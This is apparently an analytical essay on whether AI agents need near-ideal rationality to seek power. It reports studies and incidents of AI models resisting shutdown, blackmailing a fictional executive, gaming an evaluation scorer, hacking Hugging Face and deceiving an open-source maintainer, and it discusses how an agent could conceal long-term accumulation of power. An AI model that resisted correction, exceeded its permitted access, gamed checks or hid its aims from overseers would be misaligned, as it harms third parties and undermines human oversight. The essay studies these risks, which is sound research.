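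All these routes depend on behaviour that has worked before or that a human has demonstrated. A squirrel would gain a lot from the key to a grain store, but it has no behaviour that responds to keys. Planning matters most when an opportunity is new. Even so, small steps can add up to power on a scale that nobody planned. Humans came to dominate other species without anyone intending it, through many generations of people making slightly better tools or settling slightly further away.

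### Small and large ambitions

Keeping a process running is the most modest goal. A fixed rule, like the restart script, is enough if the same few things keep going wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, gives the example of a system that manages a supply chain. It might line up backup suppliers, hold on to its computing resources and resist being shut down at a critical time, just because these things keep deliveries on schedule. The system needs more knowledge than the script requires, but it only has to reason about deliveries.

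Gathering extra resources is a little harder, because the agent has to notice that something is available and worth the trouble. This takes very little foresight if the resource is easy to get. Few people try to become billionaires, but as Carlsmith remarks, most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Slight irrationality, such as forgetting to cash it for a week, would not stop them from becoming billionaires.

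Accumulating power secretly over a long period requires much more ability. The agent has to represent what other people know and how they would react, then adjust its behaviour to avoid looking odd to them. There is some evidence that ambitious people have a reason to hide their ambition. *Be careful what you wish for* found that people give less status to someone who seems to want it. In one experiment, participants read about a person with a strong work ethic. Some learned that the person wanted status, and others that the person wanted to achieve things. The behaviour was the same, so the experiment tested whether the motive alone would make people respect the person less.

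Habits could also help with concealment, since an agent that had learned to keep quiet about its plans wouldn't have to decide to do so each time. But these habits would have to work in every conversation and every audit, whereas an agent that only wanted extra resources could be careless on most days and still get them.

An agent trying to take control of a society would also face opponents who respond to what it does, and situations that training or imitation had not prepared it for. It would probably need several of the abilities that Carlsmith lists as sources of power in today's world, such as military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. The claim that power-seeking requires an unusually rational agent is therefore most plausible for this kind of power-seeking.

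The number of steps an agent needs to gain power depends heavily on where it starts. A system that began with only an internet connection might need hundreds of successful steps, while one that people had gradually put in charge of a country's payments, power stations and military communications might need only a few.

### How errors add up

A simple calculation illustrates why longer plans require more follow-through. Suppose each step of a plan succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the plan. A plan with n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any real agent.

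| Steps in the plan | 90% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

An agent that is 90% reliable will usually complete a three-step plan, but will complete a 100-step plan only about once in 38,000 attempts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a plan can be before its chance of success falls to some level s. The answer is approximately

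H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at one half, H is about 7 steps for an agent that is 90% reliable, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent attempt plans about ten times as long. Gains in reliability that are barely noticeable in a short task could therefore determine whether a long campaign for power is feasible.

The calculation gives a low chance of success because it assumes that the agent can't correct its mistakes. Suppose instead that the agent can try each step up to three times, and that each try independently has a 90% chance of success. All three tries fail only once in a thousand cases, so each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the 100-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time. The agent is no more reliable on each try than before, but noticing its failures and trying again can make up for much of its inconsistency.

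Retrying only helps if the agent notices that a step has failed, though. If it detects only nine out of ten of its failures and carries on after the others, its chance of finishing the 100 steps drops from 90% to 31%. If it detects half of them, its chance is 0.4%. Retrying also doesn't help with a mistake that the agent would make every time. If each step has a one-in-twenty chance of depending on a false belief, such as that the purchasing account no longer exists, the plan has at most a 0.6% chance of succeeding, however many times the agent retries.

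Errors may also cause further errors, which breaks the assumption that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier answers, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem.

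Secrecy makes errors harder to repair, because a mistake may expose the agent. An agent with a one in a thousand chance of exposing itself each day has a 69% chance of staying hidden for a year and less than a 3% chance of staying hidden for ten. If it took only one risky action a month, with the same chance of exposure each time, its chance of staying hidden for ten years would rise to 89%. So a patient agent that knew how unreliable it was could choose a plan with fewer risky actions, though it would gain power more slowly.

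### Spare resources as protection against error

Unreliability can make power more useful as well as harder to get. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) describes one kind of power as being in a position to achieve a goal even if circumstances change. In its example, two people are on their way to an airport, and one has enough money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. The money makes that person more powerful because they can change plans.

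The taxi money adds nothing for a flawless planner in a fully known world, where the bus is certain to run and the traveller is certain to catch it. If the bus breaks down one time in ten, the money raises a punctual traveller's chance of arriving on time from 90% to nearly 100%. If a disorganised traveller also oversleeps and misses the bus one day in five, the chance without the money is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so the money adds about 28 percentage points, nearly three times as much as for the punctual traveller.

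Levinstein and Rushing make a similar point using chess. Early in a game, when players can't foresee their opponent's moves, they try to control the centre of the board because this helps in many positions. Near the end, they can often calculate a way to checkmate and play directly for it. A player who could calculate the whole game from the first move wouldn't need to care about the centre as such.

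Extra resources don't help every unreliable agent, however. If an agent completes some step with probability p, a second try raises its chance of success by p(1 − p). This is 9 percentage points for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and 25 points at 50%, but only 9 points at 10%, because such an agent will probably fail the second try too. The traveller who oversleeps may also have spent the taxi money the night before. If that happens half the time, the money adds 14 points to the traveller's chance of success instead of 28.

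An agent that builds up reserves by reasoning must also expect things to go wrong. An overconfident agent could fail to collect spare resources even if it badly needed them. Levinstein and Rushing argue that seeking this kind of power takes at least four abilities: distinguishing how the world is from how one wants it to be, judging how fragile a plan is, working backwards from a goal to its preconditions, and breaking those preconditions down into further ones. These abilities seem necessary for an agent that has to invent a new safeguard, but not for every agent that has one. A squirrel stores nuts without needing any of these abilities, or at least without needing to apply them to winter.

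Protecting against surprises doesn't require power over people. Levinstein and Rushing consider an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi for as long as possible. It could seize every chip factory, but a healthy economy that keeps making and improving chips might protect its project better. They expect advanced AI systems with goals to seek robustness, but are much less sure that these systems would seek control of the resources humans depend on. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, though this is a personal judgement, not a calculation.

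They do think an AI might turn to more aggressive measures if it saw humans as a real threat to its survival. An agent preparing for surprises could also prepare for people trying to stop it, and some precautions work equally well against people and accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions that AI systems might make backup copies of themselves in case humans deactivated some of them. A copy that a system had stored on another computer in case of hardware failure would also survive that kind of shutdown.

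## Power-seeking behaviour in today's AI systems

Current language models are far from ideally rational. A model given the same instructions twice may do the task properly the first time and cheat the second, and a small change in wording can alter what it does. If only a nearly ideal agent would seek power, these models should hardly ever do so.

Since 2025, researchers have observed models blocking their own shutdown, blackmailing a fictional executive and breaking into computers outside their tests. For each case we can ask whether the model gained any power, whether it sought that power as a means to a goal, and how consistently it behaved. The question about means is the hardest, because a model could do the same thing for several reasons:

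- It may have worked out that the act would help with its goal. If so, it should lose interest once the act stops being useful.
- It may have misread its instructions, in which case clearer instructions should end the behaviour.
- It may be playing a role, such as the scheming computer in a story. Its behaviour should then depend heavily on how much the situation resembles fiction.
- Training may have given it a habit, which it would follow even when it gained nothing.

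More than one of these can be true at once. Researchers mostly judge a model's motives from the reasoning it writes before acting, but that reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what caused the action.

### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, began its shutdown experiments in 2025. It gave models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

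*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports the full results, from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Interference rates reached 97% in some sets of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. But the models differed greatly, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

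Models were also less likely to allow the shutdown when the instruction to do so was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight. An agent that understood the instruction and weighed it consistently against the task would have no obvious reason to behave this way.

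The main objection to these experiments is that the models were confused about what people wanted. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in Palisade's experiment and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The model stopped resisting when the team told it explicitly that complying with shutdown took priority.

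Palisade's researchers had also tried stronger wordings, including one that placed shutdown above every other instruction. Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed. Confusion may therefore explain Gemini's behaviour better than that of OpenAI's models. Researchers on both sides agree that the models resisted largely to finish the task, rather than because of a general drive to survive.

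If anything, this makes the results more relevant to instrumental convergence, which concerns survival as a means to other goals, roughly how Gemini seems to have treated it. But the reanalysis undermines the claim that Gemini knowingly defied the people in charge. It also shows that adding one sentence about priorities can be enough to stop the behaviour.

The models gained very little power. They kept themselves running long enough to answer a few more questions, and the experiment gave them no use for more time.

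### Blackmail and other invented scenarios

For its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave sixteen models access to the emails of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. It could threaten to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

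*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as attributing such behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. Misread instructions are a less plausible explanation here than in Palisade's experiment, because some models still resorted to blackmail when the researchers added explicit warnings against harmful behaviour.

Role-play is harder to rule out. Anthropic's researchers presented the threat of replacement alongside the executive's secret and left the model few other ways to prevent the replacement. We can therefore infer little from the 96% blackmail rate about how often a model would look for damaging information in an ordinary office. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.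 If it had only been role-playing, we might have expected more blackmail when it recognised the scenario as invented. But a model that suspects a test also has a reason to behave well, and a model can role-play without writing that the scenario is fictional.

Some models blackmailed the executive even when the replacement didn't conflict with their assigned goal. It's unclear what goal the blackmail would then have served. The models may have placed some value on continuing to operate, or they may have imitated the many characters in human writing who do.

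*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) looked for instrumental goals more directly. It introduced a set of test scenarios called InstrumentalEval and used it to compare models trained by directly rewarding success, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. The researchers expected the first group to show more instrumental goals. In an early experiment, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

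A model might copy itself because copies could help it make money, or because it is imitating the self-copying machines common in fiction and in writing about AI risk. A single scenario can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to test versions in which copies are useful and versions in which they waste money. A model that was reasoning about how to make money would copy itself mainly when copies were useful.

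Fortune (2026) reported on other experiments, by University of California researchers, in which models acted to preserve other models despite having nothing obvious to gain. The researchers called this peer preservation. The models may have learned from human writing to protect others. The researchers also suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Either tendency would make it harder for people to switch AI systems off, even if no model had reasoned that it needed the others for a goal of its own.

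### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case so far involved real computers. In July 2026, OpenAI ran at least tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident and published their account as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

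The agents that started the message board were usually working on tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. However, they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. So they began to look for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and some hoped to find out how it worked by breaking into Hugging Face.

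The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave for joining. All 100 had joined in the peak hour, and each could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
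| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target of its task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They add that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for the analysis and one of the two involved in the attack, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about. Still, the main motive fits what the agents did. One of the leading coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the ExploitGym targets, and it assigned other agents to find out. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect of an agent that wanted access to those computers only as a means.

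The agents gained power by taking control of parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, obtaining private records and collecting credentials that other agents could use. Many had no definite plan for using what they gained, only a broad hope of finding something interesting to share. Two thirds of the agents in the table mentioned infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for many purposes. Their behaviour is closer to what Bostrom predicted than anything in the shutdown experiments, where the models only kept themselves running.

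The attack also rested on a false belief that OpenAI's scorer read the records. It didn't, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Here, the false belief made them seek more power than they needed. A better-informed agent with the same goal and no more scruples would still have cheated, but would not have carried out the attack.

The agents' consistency is hard to express as a single figure because their behaviour depended a great deal on what they had come across. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the message board were 6% of the total, and the true share may have been smaller. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack quickly joined it. The 700 attackers were also not independent tests, because about 95% of the agents ran on the same unreleased research model and they were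 reading each other's messages.

Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts seldom changed what they did. One agent did refuse to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting humans, and none of those agents did so.

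The group persisted for longer than many of its agents could have alone. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer divided the work among hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. The agents were often poorly organised. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied. Others confidently predicted when their systems would restart and were wrong. Even so, the group corrected many of its mistakes and built working tools, much as a firm can be more reliable than its employees.

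The self-sacrifice doesn't fit the usual picture of an agent that seeks power for its own final goal. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it. The agents used means-end reasoning to work out how to deceive the scorer, but a trained habit of helping others may have led them to do it together.

### Unauthorised attacks in government tests

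The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it announced that every model it had tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported. AISI defines cheating as achieving the task's goal through a prohibited or out-of-scope action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often didn't admit it.

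A week later, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own evaluations had targeted real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had given seven models internet access and run them through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

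Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, so the agent didn't gain the influence it was after. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

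AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. In several runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI points out that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack, but nobody had told them how they could and couldn't use the internet. This might excuse an agent for visiting the wrong website, but it doesn't explain why an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger, since it could hardly have thought the evaluators wanted that.

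The agent may have been role-playing. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and its analysis of this question gave mixed results. An agent that believed it was in an exercise might have regarded the maintainer as part of it, though the effect on the maintainer was the same either way.

AISI then designed a simulation using what it had learned from earlier incidents. In September 2026 it reported results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, which it had tested before release with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated outside software in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

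If we ran Astra twice under the same conditions, and each run independently had a 29.2% chance of a completed attack, there would be about a 41% chance that one run included an attack and the other didn't (2 × 0.292 × 0.708). The chance of such a difference is 12% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, so the model that attacked most often was also the least consistent of the three. Even Sol's lower attack rate would matter if people used many copies, because the chance of at least one completed attack in 20 independent runs would be about 73%.

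AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. By contrast, a clearer instruction had eliminated Gemini's resistance to shutdown in Google DeepMind's reanalysis. Misunderstanding is therefore a weaker explanation for Astra's behaviour, at least in the runs with the rewritten instructions.

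Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A conscientious employee might also ask, but probably wouldn't take that answer as permission to attack someone. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation.

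OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face attack to see whether models would go beyond their authorised targets when given difficult or impossible tasks. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also reports that Astra is much less likely than Sol to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or bypassing controls in realistic office settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised the launch announcement for omitting the independent findings, though the accompanying system card describes them.

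Both sets of figures could be accurate. Training may have taught Astra to respect limits in situations like those in OpenAI's test without teaching it to respect them everywhere. A messy agent, in Carlsmith's sense, could easily respect limits in one setting and plan without restraint in another. If so, we can't describe a model's tendency to seek power with a single percentage, and a rate of zero in one test doesn't rule out a high rate in another.

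### From single episodes to lasting power

These cases suggest that an agent doesn't need to be exceptionally rational to seek power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had false beliefs, quarrelled over shared equipment and often couldn't explain what the attack was for, but they still gained access to another company's servers. Few of the cases look like pure accidents of wording or imitation, because the agents kept changing their approach when something blocked them.

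The cases tell us much less about agents that would pursue power for years. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that people tend to run together:

1. Some current systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Some future systems will probably do so too, unless developers intervene substantially.
3. Some of those future systems will probably resist even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe.

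Palisade's experiments support the first claim. They do little to support the third, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish a few simple problems might not do the same when human survival is at stake.

In each episode, the agents were also working on a task that people had set. No agent is known to have kept its access for later use after finishing its task. The Hugging Face attackers often worked around automated security checks, but mostly when a check blocked their next move. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the attackers were trying to avoid detection by humans. An agent that meant to accumulate power over a long period would have to hide this from people, which these agents mostly didn't try to do.

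However, the agents had little opportunity to show long-term ambitions. The main message board had been running for just over three days when a large share of its users stopped at once, probably because an outside process had shut them down. We can't infer from a few days' work on one task what a model would do with a year and a budget. We also can't tell from these cases how common such behaviour is in ordinary use, because the evaluators had disabled safeguards and many of the tasks were impossible or nearly so. In August, AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but in September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, as Help Net Security reported.

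There are early signs that what one agent gains can persist after its run ends. In the AISI incident, an agent left public instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. After most of the Hugging Face attackers had stopped, another group of agents rediscovered their message board and adopted their method of signing messages. None of these agents needed a plan that extended beyond its own run, because later agents could start with what earlier ones had left.

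## Arguments about whether superintelligent agents would be highly rational

The Hugging Face attack lasted only a few days, so it is weak evidence about whether a superintelligent agent would be consistent enough to pursue power for years. Much of the debate therefore relies on general arguments, and the simplest starts from what "superintelligent" means.

### The argument from the definition

A superintelligent agent far outperforms the best humans at nearly all important tasks. Suppose the courier agent can best deliver its parcels on time by getting access to the firm's purchasing account. An agent that kept missing opportunities like this would deliver fewer parcels than one that took them. So an agent that achieves its goals extremely well must usually be means-end rational, meaning that it takes good means to its goals.

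Some of what power-seeking requires does follow from the definition of superintelligence. The important tasks include military strategy, politics and business, and it is hard to see how a system could beat the best humans at these without knowing how people gain power and what they can do with it. Running a company for ten years is also a task, and a system that does it better than any human must be able to stick to a plan, or at least have something outside it that keeps the plan on course.

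But a system could far outperform humans and still fall well short of ideal rationality. Suppose a business comes across 100 worthwhile opportunities in a year, and the best human manager takes 30 of them. A system that took 60 would do twice as well but still miss 40, which might include most of those that would increase its own power.

The tasks usually come from someone else, too. An accountant can save her clients millions and forget to file her own tax return. Similarly, a system could tell a general how to capture a city without considering what it could itself do with one. Defining superintelligence as skill at achieving one's own goals would avoid this problem, but under that definition, a system could outperform humans at every task without being superintelligent.

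### Losing out through inconsistency

Another argument generalises the money pump, in which an agent with cyclic preferences pays for a series of trades and ends up where it began. Omohundro (2008) claimed that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and act more like the rational agents of economic theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made a related case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). A common version of the argument goes like this:

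1. Unless an agent maximises expected utility, it will be liable to follow dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in a way it cares about and better in no way.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will maximise expected utility.

People who make this argument often add that such agents will probably gather resources and resist being shut down.

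Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, rejects the first premise. Its defenders cite several theorems, but Thornley examined them and found that none establishes the premise.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern; Savage | An agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet certain conditions | Any mention of losses |
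| Dutch book arguments | An agent can be led into bets that lose money for certain if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Any mention of losses or preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable assignment of probabilities | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

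In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson also set out money-pump arguments for the individual conditions. Thornley points out that these depend on debatable assumptions, and that the arguments for the conditions other than completeness assume completeness. The argument for continuity shows only that some agents would pay a cent to remove an arbitrarily small risk of something terrible, which isn't a sure loss. A great deal therefore depends on whether an agent can have incomplete preferences without losing anything as a result.

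Suppose an agent is deciding how to spend a bequest to a town. It can choose a library with €1,000 of new books (A), the same library without the books (A−) or a playground (B). It prefers A to A−, but has no preference between the playground and either version of the library. This lack of preference isn't indifference, because if the agent were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer B to A−.

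No utility function can represent these preferences. The agent has no preference between A and B or between B and A−, so all three would need equal utility. But the agent prefers A to A−, so A would need higher utility.

Suppose the agent has chosen A, and someone offers it B instead. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. Someone then offers it A− in place of B, and it may accept that too. It has lost €1,000 of books and gained nothing. The agent can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having turned down A, it will refuse A− and keep the playground. Under this rule, it always ends up with A or B, and it never has to act against a preference, because it didn't prefer A− to B.

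Thornley proves that a rule like this protects an agent from every money pump of this type. The rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. A conflict could arise only if every remaining option were worse than one the agent had turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would have avoided that situation. Unlike a simple maximiser, the agent has to remember which options it has turned down.

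### Replies to Thornley

A critic who commented on Thornley's essay offered his own theorem, which says that if nobody can money-pump an agent, its preferences contain no cycles. The critic called this a coherence theorem and thought Thornley's definition of the term was too narrow. Thornley accepted the theorem, but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker property than maximising expected utility. They disagreed mainly about words, since the critic also thought that theorems alone can't support the case for AI risk, which still needs an argument that AI systems will have goals.

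In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth gives a more substantial reply, withdrawing his earlier claim that incomplete preferences are harmless. He now holds that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better, even by its original standards, by making a commitment or changing itself so that its preferences are more complete.

Suppose the town's agent is a committee of two, one of whom cares about reading and the other about exercise, and each can veto any change. One proposed trade would raise the reading score by 10 and lower the exercise score by 1, and another would do the reverse. Each member vetoes the trade that lowers their score, so neither trade happens. If they had accepted both, each score would have risen by 9. Even if only one trade will come up, and each is equally likely, agreeing beforehand to accept it would raise each score by an expected ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5. The committee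 could get these gains by adding the two scores and accepting any trade that raises the total, which would amount to maximising a utility function.

Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument considers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule" under which the agent refuses any trade that lowers one of its scores. An agent that planned ahead would see that a plan to accept whichever trade came up was better on both scores. When the trade arrived, the agent would have no preference against accepting it, so it could keep to the plan.

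This seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it also makes the dispute less important for predicting behaviour.

When the two scores conflict repeatedly, a far-sighted agent with incomplete preferences will behave much like one that adds them together. It will also want anything that helps with both. An extra million euros would pay for a library and a playground, so an agent that can't rank the two projects still wants the money. Incomplete preferences hinder power-seeking only where gaining power would lower one of the scores. Developers could try to create gaps in an agent's preferences, for example by training it to have no preference about when people shut it down.

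### Whether an advanced agent would bother to be consistent

The second premise of the coherence argument, that advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies, is less certain than it sounds, because preventing every possible sure loss has drawbacks and the benefits are smaller than they seem. To run a money pump, somebody has to know about the flaw in the agent's preferences, want to exploit it and be able to offer the right trades. People who take advantage of others usually find it easier to lie, make threats or use their better knowledge of the market, and consistent preferences don't protect an agent against any of these.

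Computing power that an agent uses to check its preferences can't be used to learn about the market, and with limited computing power, the agent would fall short of ideal rationality anyway.

An inconsistent agent may also have a reason not to build a consistent successor. The agent described earlier prefers server contract A to B, B to C and C to A. To make its successor consistent, it has to remove one of these preferences, perhaps by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A, a contract the first agent considers worse.

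Some successful organisations have inconsistencies of this kind. If a company's three directors rank three options differently and decide by majority vote, the board can have the same cyclic preferences as the agent with the server contracts. Many companies keep voting this way despite fierce competition, presumably because the cycles seldom do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

Yudkowsky's position allows for some of this. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (2015), he claims only that humans won't be able to spot a sufficiently advanced agent's inconsistencies, because the agent would have found and corrected any that humans could spot. Similarly, a club chess player can't find the mistakes in a grandmaster's games, though a strong engine can. This claim is more plausible than the claim that such an agent would be perfectly consistent, and it may be enough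 for arguments about safety, since an agent doesn't have to be ideally rational to outmanoeuvre people.

We should expect pressure towards consistency mainly in situations that an agent meets often, or in which somebody might exploit the agent. Money and computing power come up in nearly every task, so an advanced agent will probably be fairly consistent about them. Opportunities to take over a government are rare, so an agent would have had little practice at being consistent about those.

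### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that even the conclusion of the coherence argument would tell us very little, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Take a robot that only twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 if not.

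The robot gets the highest possible utility at every step, so it counts as a perfect maximiser. The agent that pays €3 to go round the cycle of server contracts also counts as one if we suppose it wanted exactly that sequence of trades.

The coherence argument therefore faces a dilemma. If utilities belong to outcomes such as libraries and playgrounds, an agent can avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility. If they can belong to whole histories, every agent maximises expected utility, and we can't infer from this that an agent will seek power.

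AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour and doesn't logically require an agent to pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also calls Shah's argument technically sound, but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. One way to restore a connection is to consider only fairly simple utility functions. An agent that has made 100 yes-or-no observations could be in any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) situations, and no computer could store a separate, arbitrary preference for each. A real agent has to use a shorter description of what to do, and a goal is one such description. But a habit of twitching can be described even more briefly, so simplicity alone doesn't guarantee a goal.

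*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) defends the weaker claim stated in its title. Such a force might act on an agent that has both goals and pointless habits. Suppose the courier agent wants parcels to arrive on time but also sends every van once round the block before it leaves. The agent has a reason to drop this habit, because the detours delay parcels, but the habit gives it no reason to drop its goal. If the agent can change itself, the changes will therefore tend to favour the goal. The twitching robot has no goal, so this force doesn't act on it.

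### Pressure from developers and customers

Developers often reward AI systems for results, such as a program that runs or a correct proof, and an agent that acted without making progress towards those results would earn few rewards. The theorems give us no reason to expect advanced agents to care about outcomes, but this kind of training does. The argument depends on how developers train AI systems, so it could fail for systems trained differently.

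Customers add to the pressure because they want agents that can finish long tasks, where a small gain in reliability could be worth a lot of money.

Customers, however, pay for reliability at their own tasks. A firm wants an agent that finishes the accounts on time, and will be alarmed if the agent starts planning to take control of the accounts department. Developers can also make a system more reliable without making the agent inside it more rational. They can add automatic checks, run several copies and compare the answers, or set deadlines, much as an organisation does with unreliable employees.

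Still, it may be hard to train an agent for year-long tasks without giving it most of the skills that power-seeking requires. The agent has to notice when a step has failed, plan backwards from a distant goal, replace lost resources and deal with people who get in its way. Developers can punish it for using these skills to gain power for itself, but they can't leave the skills out, because the tasks require them. This seems the most persuasive argument for expecting superintelligent agents to be highly rational, because it doesn't depend on anyone using a money pump to exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences.

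### Superhuman habits

The main counterargument is that a messy agent could be superhuman within the options it knows and never look beyond them. Suppose an agent has practised on millions of simulated hospitals and now handles staffing, purchasing and schedules better than any human, but none of the simulations allowed it to influence the hospital's board. If getting a new board member appointed would solve a budget problem, the agent might still keep rearranging shifts, because none of its habits involves lobbying.

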